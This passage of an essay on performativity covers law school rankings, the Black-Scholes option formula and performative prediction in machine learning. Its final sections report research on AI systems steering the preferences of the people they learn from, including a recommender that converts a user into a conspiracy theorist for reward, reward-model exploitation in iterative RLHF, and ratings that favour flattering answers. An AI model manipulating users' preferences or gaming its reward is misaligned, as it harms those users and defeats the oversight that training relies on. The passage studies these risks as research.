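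On this evidence, Schmalbeck was right that law schools' reputations are very durable, but his work should not be taken to show that rankings cannot change them. Rankings change them slowly, and the effect seems strongest for the schools professors know least about.

Applicants had more at stake. Sauder and Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006) used admissions data from 1993 to 2003. According to Stake and Alexeev's summary, a rise of one place within the top 50 brought a school about 19 more applications, and slightly more of the students it admitted chose to enrol. Stake and Alexeev also found that a better score one year predicted a higher median LSAT the next, but they point out that a large donation could produce the same pattern. If a school received the donation in summer, professors could rate the school higher in the autumn survey, and the next year's applicants could respond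 to the donation rather than to the improved rank.

Employers are the exception. After controlling for students' test scores, Stake and Alexeev found no evidence that a change in rank affected graduates' starting salaries or their chances of getting a job, though their salary data were weaker than the rest. The finding still matters for the idea that rankings are self-fulfilling, because a better-paid job is one of the main things applicants hope to get from a higher-ranked school.

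### What interviews cannot show

The interviews show how the ranking could have changed schools, and they reveal motives that a regression can't. They are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the ranking. A dean who put money into scholarships for high scorers may remember doing it for the ranking, but law schools were already competing for those students. Deans may also blame the magazine because doing so makes an unpopular decision easier to defend.

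Interviews also cannot show how common something was. The story of the two elite schools shows that shared applicants can switch, but not how often they do. People may also be more candid about gaming at a rival school than at their own.

A change in someone's standard is the hardest thing to detect in an interview. Administrators who complain that the ranking has distorted their school must be judging it by some other standard, so their complaints are partly evidence that the older standard survived. Those who have fully adopted the magazine's standard may have nothing to complain about and may not remember thinking differently. A better test would be to have people compare detailed descriptions of schools, with names and ranks removed, repeatedly over many years. Espeland and Sauder had no such record from before 1990.

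### An accident that becomes real

A small invented example shows how much difference it makes whether schools themselves respond to their scores. Two law schools are equally good, with a quality of 50. One has a reputation of 50. The other has a reputation of 60 by accident, perhaps because a television series was set there. Each school's score is

score = 0.4 × reputation + 0.6 × quality

The plain school scores 50 and the famous one scores 54. Suppose that each school's reputation and quality move halfway to its score each year. After a year, professors have lowered their opinion of the famous school from 60 to 57, while its score has attracted better students and more money, which have raised its quality from 50 to 52. Its score is still 54, because the fall in reputation and the rise in quality cancel out. The plain school stays at 50 throughout.

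| Year | Reputation, if quality responds | Quality, if it responds | Reputation, if quality is fixed | Quality, if fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 57 | 52 | 57 | 50 |
| 2 | 55.5 | 53 | 54.9 | 50 |
| 3 | 54.8 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 50 |
| 10 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 50.3 | 50 |

Reputation and quality both settle at 54, so four of the ten points of undeserved reputation have become real quality. Someone who first looked at the figures in year ten would find that the score matched the school's quality almost perfectly, and could not tell from them that the difference between the two schools began with a television series.

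If quality does not respond to the score, the effect of the accident fades. Reputation still moves halfway to the score each year, but the score now falls along with reputation, and after ten years the effect is almost gone. Stake and Alexeev prove more generally that when a score combines one factor that follows the score with another that does not, the score converges on the factor that does not.

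Real schools probably fall somewhere in between, because opinions can change faster than schools. If quality closed only a tenth of the distance each year while reputation still closed half, the famous school would settle at about 51.2, and only about one of the original ten points would become real quality.

"Quality" in this example means quality by an unchanged standard. Test scores are among the things a school's rank is most likely to affect, but people disagree about how much stronger test-takers improve a school. Someone who thinks they matter a great deal will say that much of the accidental difference in rank became a real difference in quality, while someone who cares about teaching or graduates' earnings may say that hardly any of it did.

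### The boycott and the new formula

In November 2022 Yale Law School, which U.S. News had put first in every ranking since 1990, announced that it would stop giving the magazine data. Harvard did the same that day. Yale objected that the formula discouraged schools from supporting graduates who went into public-interest work and from giving financial aid to the students who needed it most. Many other prominent schools refused to provide detailed information, as Frye and Ryan (2025) recount in *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings*.

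U.S. News can still rank a school that refuses to supply data, because it has its own surveys and the American Bar Association publishes a good deal of information about every school it accredits. U.S. News did change its formula, moving weight from reputation and selectivity to what happens to graduates.

| Part of the score | Mid-2000s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 40% | 25% |
| Selectivity | 25% | 10% |
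| Jobs and bar passage | 20% | 58% |
| Faculty and library resources | 15% | 7% |

Employment now counts for 33%, and the LSAT and the GRE, another admissions test, for only 5%, according to Above the Law's *All You Need to Know About the 2025 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2025). TaxProf Blog reported that U.S. News kept the same factors and weights for 2026. In the invented example, a reputation weight of 25% would give the famous school a score of 52.5 instead of 54, so less of its accidental advantage would turn into a real one.

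Ranks now change much more from year to year. In *The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings*, Tobin (2024) noted that several schools had moved more than fifteen places in one year and doubted that their teaching had changed much. Frye and Ryan suspect that the magazine wanted volatile ranks to keep schools' attention. The volatility doesn't prove this, because employment figures for a single graduating class would naturally vary more than reputations.

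Applicants may have stopped following the rankings. Frye and Ryan compared changes in schools' ranks with changes in the grades and LSAT scores of the students who enrolled the following year. These changes were at best very weakly related, and often went in opposite directions. Frye and Ryan conclude that applicants now get their information elsewhere. Alternatively, applicants may still care about rank but have learned to ignore a jump that may reverse the next year.

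In April 2026 Stanford took first place alone in the law school rankings, after sharing it with Yale for three years. Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026) reports that this was the first time Yale had not been at the top since 1990. The columnist recalled choosing Yale some thirty years earlier simply because it was the highest-ranked school to admit him.

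Professors' opinions of law schools have changed much less than the schools' overall ranks. TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026) lists both ranks for 194 schools. Berkeley is joint fifth for reputation but sixteenth overall, while Texas A&M is joint 48th for reputation and 22nd overall. These gaps offer a new test of the echo effect. If Texas A&M's reputation rose at the pace Stake once measured for schools outside the top 17, it would climb about one place a year.

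Some readers have rejected the results. In December 2025 the law professor Derek Muller projected that Yale and Harvard would share fifth place with Duke. A commentator at Above the Law (2025) called the exercise a clown car and told readers that anyone choosing the University of Virginia over Yale had "messed up". The commentator was applying an older standard, under which Yale belongs near the top whatever the formula produces.

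The ranking partly shaped that standard too. American lawyers still talk about the "T14", the schools that filled the top fourteen places in U.S. News for decades. Yale would have been famous without the magazine, but the only obvious reason to draw the line at fourteen is that the same schools kept filling those places. Lawyers who now object that the wrong schools are in the top fourteen are using a category that came from earlier rankings.

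## How an option-pricing formula changed option prices

People disagree about what makes a law school good, so it is hard to say how far the rankings came true. Option prices allow a more exact test. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a formula that gives the price of a stock option in dollars and cents, and researchers can compare its results with what traders actually paid. (Merton is the son of the sociologist who named the self-fulfilling prophecy.)

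MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, studied the Chicago exchange where traders first used the formula on a large scale. They concluded that the formula came to fit prices because traders used it and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it described a pattern that had been there all along.

### The hedging argument

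A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, up to a certain date. A put option gives the right to sell. The holder of either can let it lapse, so the most a buyer can lose is the price of the option.

Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth either $120 or $90 in a year. A call with a strike price of $100 will then be worth either $20 or nothing. A trader sells three of these calls and buys two shares. If the share price rises, the two shares are worth $240 and the trader owes the call buyers $60, which leaves $180. If it falls, the two shares are worth $180 and the trader owes nothing, so the trader has $180 either way.

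Ignoring interest, a guaranteed $180 next year should cost $180 today. The two shares cost $200, so selling the three calls has to bring in $20, or about $6.67 each. If calls sold for $8, the trader would pay only $176 for a guaranteed $180, and others would copy the trade until the price of calls fell. If they sold for $5, the opposite trade would make money. Exploiting price differences like these at little or no risk is called arbitrage.

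The calculation does not use the chance that the share will rise, which earlier economists had struggled to estimate. Around 1960 Case Sprenkle, a graduate student at Yale, worked out a formula that depended on how much investors expected a share to rise and how they felt about risk, but he could not estimate either from market prices.

*An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes how the mathematician Edward Thorp used shares to hedge contracts similar to options in the 1960s. He reached almost the same formula as Black and Scholes, partly by guesswork, and began trading on it in 1967. Black and Scholes added a theoretical argument that a properly hedged position can earn only the interest on a safe loan. Merton showed that a trader who could adjust the hedge continuously would have no risk.

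For a call on a share that pays no dividends, the formula is

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

where

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

C is the price of the call, S the current share price and K the strike price. T is the time left until the option expires, in years, and r is the yearly interest rate on a riskless loan. Sigma (σ) is the volatility, roughly the standard deviation of the share's yearly percentage change. N(d) is the probability that a number drawn at random from a standard bell curve is below d, and ln is the natural logarithm.

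For a one-year call with a strike price of $100 on a share trading at $100, with interest at 5% and volatility at 20%, d₁ is 0.35 and d₂ is 0.15. N(d₁) is then 0.6368 and N(d₂) is 0.5596, so the price is 100 × 0.6368 − 95.12 × 0.5596, or about $10.45. N(d₁) also gives the hedge. The seller of this call would hold about 0.64 of a share against it and adjust that amount as the share price moves.

Anyone can look up four of the five inputs, but nobody knows how volatile a share will be over the coming year. Traders therefore often start with the option's market price and use the formula to solve for volatility. The result is called the option's implied volatility. If the same call sells for $14.23, its implied volatility is 30%. Implied volatilities can be used to test the formula without forecasting volatility. Since volatility is a property of the share, all options on it that expire on the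 same date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices.

### How well the prices fitted

Black and Scholes published a test of the formula in 1972. Options then traded only in a small, informal market in New York, and the test used prices from one broker's diaries. The formula matched those prices only approximately. Option sellers generally got higher prices than the formula gave, and the errors varied systematically with the volatility of the share.

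The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973. Scholes's student Dan Galai found that its early prices were even further from the formula's prices than New York's had been. By the second half of the 1970s, according to MacKenzie, Chicago's differences were too small to matter economically.

Rubinstein (1994), in *Implied Binomial Trees*, measured how well the formula fit option prices in later years. For pairs of options that differed only in strike price, he found the volatility that minimized the larger of the two percentage errors. Whatever the true volatility is, at least one option in the pair must differ from the formula's price by at least that minimized error.

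| Period | Options tested | Deviation from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1973 | New York, one broker's records | Approximate fit, with sellers favoured |
| From 1973 | Chicago, early trading | Larger than in New York |
| 1976–78 | Chicago, 30 individual shares | About 2% |
| 1986 | S&P 500 share index | 0.7% |
| 1987 | S&P 500 share index | 1.6% |
| 1988 | S&P 500 share index | 7.0% |
| 1990 | S&P 500 share index | 11.2% |
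| 1992 | S&P 500 share index | 15.3% |

The index figures compare calls with strike prices about 9% below and 9% above the index's current level. Rubinstein thought a 2% error was small enough for the formula to be a good working guide, but too large for professional dealers.

His figures are strong evidence of a break after 1987, because he used the same measure on the same kind of option throughout. They don't cover the earlier improvement, since they begin when the fit was already good. The evidence for that improvement comes from comparing studies that used different data and methods.

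The fit is also harder to measure than the table suggests. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, gives an example from Rubinstein's research on the 1970s. While Polaroid's share price apparently stayed at $37.50, the same call option traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50. That range is wider than the errors Rubinstein was looking for, so he used averages and left out trades from the first and last 1,000 seconds of each day.

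### From printed sheets to changed rules

Black sold traders printed sheets of theoretical option prices. Traders could use the sheets without understanding the formula or even believing in it, which is one reason MacKenzie prefers the term "performativity" to "self-fulfilling prophecy". Sellers could also use the formula to work out how to hedge, so they felt safe charging less. This is consistent with the direction in which prices moved, since sellers in New York had been charging more than the formula price.

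Copying the sheets would have been enough to make prices fit the formula, but many traders also used the formula for arbitrage. Suppose that two calls on the same share have implied volatilities of 30% and 20%. A trader sells the first, which looks expensive, and buys the second, which looks cheap. If enough people do this, the first price falls and the second rises until the implied volatilities are close together. Rubinstein later tested whether implied volatilities were equal, and this trading had been removing the kind of difference he looked for. Of the proposed causes, arbitrage best explains why prices came to fit the formula in the way they did. But experienced traders might have found the same bargains without the formula.

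Lower trading costs also helped. Black and Scholes assumed that trading cost nothing, that people could borrow the full price of a share at the riskless rate, and that short selling (borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later) carried no penalty. These assumptions were far from realistic in 1973. Commissions were high, and people who lent shares to short sellers kept the money from the sale as security.

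These conditions have since moved much closer to the assumptions, but much of the change had little to do with the formula. New technology made trading cheaper, and free-market economists campaigned for fewer restrictions. Large banks are a partial exception, because they use later versions of the model to find risks in their holdings that cancel each other out. This leaves them less to hedge, so their trading costs are close to zero.

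The formula had a more direct effect on the rules about borrowing. The Federal Reserve's Regulation T prevented investors from buying shares entirely on credit. Regulators made an exception for market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell options, as long as their shareholdings stayed close to the hedge given by the formula. In the example above, a dealer who had sold calls on 100 shares could borrow the whole cost of about 64 shares. Black and Scholes had assumed that people could borrow freely, and regulators then used their formula to decide who was allowed to. This effect was partly a matter of convention, in Mäki's sense, because regulators counted a holding near the formula's ratio as a hedge.

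Options had long had a bad reputation. Britain banned them in 1734 and Illinois in 1874, and the United States nearly did so after the crash of 1929. Burton Rissman, the Chicago exchange's lawyer, told MacKenzie that the formula ended the comparison with gambling, and that he never heard the word applied to options again. This is one insider's memory from about 25 years later. The exchange opened in the year the formula was published, so the formula probably did more for its growth than for its founding. Founding it took a good deal of unpaid work, which MacKenzie compares to giving blood and which the purely self-interested people of economic models would have left to others.

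Legitimacy could improve the formula's fit with prices only indirectly, by bringing in more traders. MacKenzie and Millo's conclusion depends mostly on the sheets and the arbitrage, because these affected prices directly.

### The crash and portfolio insurance

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%. The S&P 500 index fell about 20%, and S&P 500 futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index at a set price on a later date, fell 29%. Black and Scholes had assumed that share prices follow a random walk in which very large sudden moves are extremely rare. Under that assumption, the fall in the futures had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

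The options and futures exchanges were in danger. Traders who had lost money on S&P futures at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange owed about twenty times the $120 million that changed hands on a normal evening. By morning $400 million was still unpaid. According to MacKenzie, the exchange's bank agreed to cover it three minutes before trading was due to start.

The use of option theory may have helped cause the crash. A pension fund worried about falling share prices can buy put options, which gain value as shares fall. In the 1980s many funds instead used portfolio insurance, a strategy meant to give the same protection without buying puts. The hedging argument implies that anyone can reproduce a put's payoff by selling the right quantity of shares or share-index futures and adjusting that quantity as prices change.

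The strategy makes its users sell more shares as prices fall. With the same interest rate, volatility and time to run as before, a fund that wants to protect shares at $100 begins by selling 36% of them. It needs to have sold 57% if the price drops to $90, and 78% if it drops to $80.

A single small fund can sell as prices fall without affecting the market, and the theory assumes that everyone can. When many large funds follow the same strategy, each fall in prices leads to more selling, which can push prices down further. Widespread reliance on the theory therefore makes large sudden falls more likely, even though the theory assumes they hardly ever happen.

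MacKenzie calls this counterperformativity. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford distinguish it from the much more common case in which a model simply doesn't fit. Whether the crash was an example of counterperformativity depends on what caused it. Portfolio insurance probably made the crash worse, but if shares would have fallen just as far without it, the crash was only a case of a model fitting very badly.

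Anyone who held puts with low strike prices through that week made a huge profit, because the index fell and implied volatilities typically tripled or quadrupled. Afterwards these puts became much more expensive. In 1986, implied volatility ranged from about 18.5% for options with low strike prices to 17% for those with high ones. By 1992 the range was from about 19% to 12.5%. Rubinstein calls this "crash-o-phobia", which he offers as a guess about traders' motives. *The Volatility Smile and Its Implied Tree* shows the same downward slope in prices from January 1994.

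MacKenzie cites later research that found the slope too steep to be explained only by traders learning the true risk of a crash. He tentatively suggests that high prices for these options also work as a collective defence, because they discourage dealers from taking on risks that could bring down the whole market.

Traders adapted the formula after 1987 but kept using it. They even describe how far prices have moved from it using implied volatility, which they calculate with the formula. American lawyers do something similar when they use the term "T14" to complain about the latest rankings.

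### Had traders simply learned the right price?

A simpler explanation is that the formula was roughly correct from the start and market prices took a few years to approach its values. The New York market was small and its prices were hard to observe. Once thousands of people were competing on an organised exchange, their trading would have corrected bad prices with or without printed sheets.

Thorp's career fits this explanation. In the 1960s, he and his collaborator Sheen Kassouf regularly earned far more than the riskless interest rate from hedged positions, and from 1967 Thorp used his version of the formula to find grossly overpriced contracts. If the formula had become accurate only through widespread use, it should not have helped him so much when almost no one else was using it.

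Evidence also comes from markets that operated before the formula existed. In 1900 the French mathematics student Louis Bachelier modeled options on French bonds with a simpler random walk, which fit what had happened in the market reasonably well. Chambers found that prices of commodity options traded between the two world wars were closer to Black-Scholes-Merton values than earlier research had suggested. These options were no more mispriced than modern ones, and their prices responded just as strongly to changes in volatility.

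This shows that traders can get close to the formula without knowing it. It is less clear that traders in Chicago would have done so by the late 1970s. Chambers thinks his results may differ from those for older stock options partly because the markets had different institutions. But the first Chicago prices also fit the formula poorly, despite the organised exchange. A better test would compare two similar exchanges that opened at the same time, with the formula available at only one. Nobody has such a pair, and MacKenzie accepts that it is hard to be certain about causes here.

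MacKenzie answers the simpler explanation by pointing out that the fit got worse again after 1987. If the formula were the correct way to price options, traders who had learned it should have kept to it. This is a good argument against the idea that the formula is correct for all times and places, but a weaker one against the idea that traders were learning throughout. They may have learned in the 1970s that options were too expensive, and then in 1987 that protection against a crash had become too cheap.

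In *The Black-Scholes paper*, Neuberger gives a reason to think that part of the theory was a real discovery. He argues that its main contribution was to show that someone who knows how variable a share's price path will be can reproduce an option exactly, and that the continuous trading and probabilities in the original paper obscure this. If he is right, the crash discredited an assumption about share prices but left the hedging argument largely intact.

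In *On Performativity*, Brisset (2017) also disagrees with MacKenzie and Millo, but for almost the opposite reason. He denies that the model ever became self-fulfilling, and takes the crash as proof that the financial world never fitted the theory behind the model.

A single day that was so improbable under the theory can refute its assumption about share prices, but it can't show that option prices were far from the formula in earlier years. Rubinstein found that they were close to it. MacKenzie agrees that share prices never came to follow the random walk that the theory assumes, though other assumptions became more realistic.

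Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the model is supposed to describe, as Ortmann's account of performativity would suggest. The model became more accurate as a description of the relative prices of options for about a decade, probably in part because people used it. But Brisset is right that using it did not make it true of how shares behave, and portfolio insurance may even have pushed share prices further from the theory.

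### Would any formula have worked?

Even if traders' use of the formula helped to make it accurate, MacKenzie argues that they could not have done the same for a worse one. He imagines that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake, so that their formula gave half or double the price it should have, and that everyone adopted it without noticing. Either buyers or sellers would have lost money systematically, and others would have found easy opportunities for arbitrage. Such a formula might have held for a while, but it would not have lasted.

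Traders would spot some wrong prices without knowing the Black-Scholes formula, which avoids the circularity of using it as the standard of a correct price. Suppose a share costs $100 and a call gives the right to buy it for $40 within a year. With interest at 5%, the formula price is about $62. At double that price, people would be paying $124 for the right to buy a share they could buy outright for $100. At half, they could buy the call for $31, use it immediately, and get a $100 share for $71.

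Smaller mistakes could last much longer. Rubinstein notes that when trading is costly, theory usually gives only a range within which an option's price should lie. If it costs $1 to hedge the $10.45 call, nobody can make a riskless profit from a price between $9.45 and $11.45. Within that range, traders could set the price by habit or from a printed sheet. Trading costs were high in 1973, so the formula's authority could probably influence prices most in its early years. As costs fell, the range narrowed, and prices would have moved closer to the cost of hedging an option even if traders had stopped trusting economists.

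A pricing error can also persist if it rarely loses money. Before 1987, traders who sold puts with low strike prices at the formula's price charged very little for protection against a crash. In most years there was no crash, and they kept the money. The formula could seem accurate for a decade because no crash had yet exposed the error.

Every option expires, though, and its value on that day depends on the price of a share, which the people who trade the option don't normally control. This limits how far a pricing formula can change what it measures. Other measures have such a limit only if being wrong has consequences outside the measure itself. Bar exam results provide this kind of check on a law school, but the check on its reputation among professors who have never visited is much weaker. Bad advice from a chatbot about a sprained ankle can still harm the person who follows it, but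 if readers have come to prefer answers with headings, no later event will show that they were wrong to.

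## Mathematical models of systems that change the people they learn from

If a company keeps retraining a chatbot on readers' ratings, the chatbot and the readers' taste in headings could keep changing each other indefinitely, or they could settle. Which happens depends on how strongly the readers respond to the chatbot.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which loops like this settle. It covers any model whose predictions affect what it predicts. For instance, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

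About a century ago, the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any forecast with enough authority, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecaster can account for this reaction and still be right. Suppose a candidate would get 30% of the vote after a forecast of zero, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.4 of a point to the result. A forecast of 50% then comes true, because 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 50. At least one forecast will come true as long as small changes in the forecast never make the result jump.

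### When retraining settles

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whatever model a developer chooses. Perdomo and colleagues replace this assumption with a distribution map, written D(θ), which gives the data that people produce once a model with settings θ (theta) is in use. They then judge a model by its performative risk:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

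Here ℓ is the loss, a penalty for how badly the model fits a piece of data z. The settings θ appear twice because a new model changes both the predictions and the data they have to fit. A model is performatively stable if it fits the data produced by its own use at least as well as any other model would. Retraining a stable model gives the same model back.

Suppose chatbot answers differ only in their number of headings. Before the company launches a chatbot, raters prefer an average of two headings. Once a chatbot that uses m headings is in service, they prefer an average of 2 + 0.5m. The first chatbot uses no headings, and each time the company retrains it, the company matches the average that raters currently prefer.

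| Model | Headings, if taste is 2 + 0.5m | Average taste afterwards | Headings, if taste is 2 + 1.2m | Average taste afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Third | 3 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 7.28 |
| Fourth | 3.5 | 3.75 | 7.28 | 10.74 |
| In the long run | 4 | 4 | No limit | No limit |

With the weaker response, the chatbot ends up using four headings and raters want four. The measured error is the gap between those numbers, so it is zero, even though raters now want twice as many headings as they did at first. An analyst with only the latest ratings would find nothing wrong. With the stronger response, each change in the chatbot shifts the number of headings raters want by even more, so the company never catches up.

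Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε (epsilon), is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one set of data into the other. γ (gamma) is how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model. When γ is high, the best model shifts less as the data change. β (beta) is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. When β is high, a small change in the data can shift the best model a lot.

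If the loss is the squared gap between the headings an answer has and the headings a rater wants, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. A response of 0.5 meets this condition, but 1.2 does not. At 0.5, each retraining halves the remaining distance to four headings.

The proof also requires the loss to change smoothly and curve upwards everywhere. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half, and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Raters who like headings only while headings are rare would behave in much the same way.

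Nobody in the headings example is gaming anything, which is why Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, warn against treating the subject as Goodhart's law under a new name. Similarly, drivers who all take the recommended route and jam it are not trying to fool the navigation system.

The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever people used before it, so if the company removed every heading, raters would immediately go back to wanting two. This assumption seems reasonable for traffic but doubtful for taste, which may take years to form and may not change back.

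### When people respond strongly

In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the requirement that models have only a weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice". Schools and doctors often act when a prediction crosses a cutoff. A tiny change in a model can push a pupil below the cutoff for extra help, which then sharply improves the pupil's prospects. Several papers from 2026 therefore analyze what happens when influence is strong.

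The model may affect only some of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data is unaffected, the condition for convergence loosens to (1 − α)ε < γ/β. Suppose half the raters never use chatbots and go on wanting two headings, while the other half respond at the runaway rate of 1.2. The average number they want is then 2 + 0.6m, and retraining settles at five headings. The loop is stable, but hardly any rater wants five headings, because half want two and the other half want eight.

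A penalty on large values can also stop the runaway growth. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies outcomes that combine the model's own influence with a "stable signal", a part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. In the headings example, the stable signal is the raters' original taste for two headings. If the company adds a penalty equal to the square of the number of headings, each retraining produces a chatbot that uses half as many headings as raters currently want on average. Even with a response of 1.2, the chatbot then settles at 2.5 headings. Raters by that point want five, so the penalty stops the runaway growth but does not restore their original taste.

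Hardt's most hopeful result is that rankings can come to reflect quality even when the platform strongly influences what people watch. Suppose a platform retrains on how long people watch each video, and watch time is 10% the video's quality and 90% the platform's last prediction, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. One video has a quality of 1 and the other 3, but the platform starts by predicting 3 and 1. The better video's prediction overtakes the other's at the seventh retraining, and the predictions converge to the true qualities. Each retraining carries over only 90% of the previous error, so the error fades, while quality contributes to watch time in every round.

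This depends on the platform influencing both videos equally. Hardt also covers unequal influence, which can favor the worse video. If the worse video's watch time repeats 98% of the last prediction instead of 90%, with quality still adding its 10%, its prediction settles at 5, above the better video's 3. Similarly, if using chatbots changes people's taste for headings more than their taste for accuracy, retraining could settle on answers with too many headings by the readers' original standard.

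Some loops have no single stable model. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that if a developer can choose at random among several models, some mixture of them is always stable, however people respond. In the example that alternated between 1 and 0, the developer could switch at random between predictions just above and just below a half. The outcomes would be ones and zeros in equal numbers, and no fixed prediction would have fit them better than a half. But every prediction would still miss by about a half, so a stable mixture can be inaccurate.

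Finding a stable mixture can also take many attempts. Farina and Perdomo's paper on deployments sharply reduces the number needed, but in the worst case it still grows roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable settings in the model. They note that a large platform may be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The guarantee is therefore of little direct use for a chatbot, which has billions of settings.

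### Learning what people want, or changing it

In all these loops, the developer reacts to the latest data without planning to change anyone. Now suppose that raters also become more alike as they use the chatbot, so the variance of their tastes is 5 − 0.5m. The average squared error is this variance plus the squared gap between the chatbot's headings and the average taste.

| Headings | Average taste | Variance | Squared gap | Average squared error |
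|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Ordinary retraining still ends at four headings, because the average taste is the best single guess for any fixed group of raters. A system that could predict its influence on the raters would choose five. It would overshoot their average taste slightly, but their tastes would be more alike, making them easier to please.

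Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two routes to a low error learning and steering. If the raters stay as they are, moving from four headings to five raises the error from 3 to 4, so the move is a mistake in terms of learning. But the raters then change, which lowers the error by 1.25, to 2.75, so the whole improvement comes from steering. The company would have to stop retraining to keep that improvement, because raters who see five headings want 4.5 on average, and matching them would lead back to four.

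A company can use the data it already has to check whether a model is stable, but it can't tell whether the model is optimal without knowing how people would respond to models it has never released. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because nothing in the data contradicts them.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are never further apart than 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. This bound is reassuring only if L and ε are small. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst one, even when retraining reliably converges to it. For example, suppose readers' enthusiasm for a style of strength m is 0.7m, and the style costs a company ½m² to produce and earns m times that enthusiasm. Profit is then 0.2m², so a stronger style is always more profitable. But a company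 that takes current enthusiasm as fixed will choose a strength equal to it. Starting from 1, it moves to 0.7, then 0.49, and on towards zero, where it makes no profit.

Foresight looks much better when only the reward model can change. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies what happens when developers retrain a reward model on the chatbot's latest answers. The chatbot may learn to produce many bad answers of a type that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error. In small tests, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Gauthier and colleagues add a term to the chatbot's training that accounts for how its answers will affect the next reward model. This prevented the collapse in simulations and in a small language model.

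They assume throughout that what people truly want is fixed, so it is clear which answers are bad. In the headings example, what the raters want changes, and the same kind of foresight leads the system to change it further.

### Whose preferences should count?

Whether five headings is an improvement depends on whether to judge by the raters' old taste or their new one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for this problem. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system at each step takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A Dynamic Reward Markov decision process adds the person's state of mind, which determines how they score each action. The system's actions can change that state of mind.

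In one example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He scores the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is positive from the third recommendation onwards. The original Bob would never want to see such material, but the converted Bob would always want to, even if he later lost interest. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

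Going by what people want at the start can also serve them badly, as another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. In the headings example, the same rule would keep the number at two even after raters had come to want three.

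Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the person unhappy later |
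| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people to improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no thought for later | Limits what the system can do and can still favour clickbait |
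| Privileged reward | One set that someone has judged to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD, their own proposal, allows a system to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as having no AI according to every set of preferences that person could come to have. It then rules out any policy that could be improved according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets both conditions is doing nothing.

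Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that if converted people give higher average scores in the long run, a system that maximizes the sum of scores as they come in and plans far enough ahead will always convert them. A system that plans only one step ahead avoids slow manipulation, but its objective does not penalize clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later.

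They think that the usual way of training chatbots resembles the final-reward objective, because raters compare answers after reading them, so an answer that flatters or persuades a rater gets a higher rating. The resemblance is loose because it depends on several simplifications, and most raters judge a short exchange rather than months of influence.

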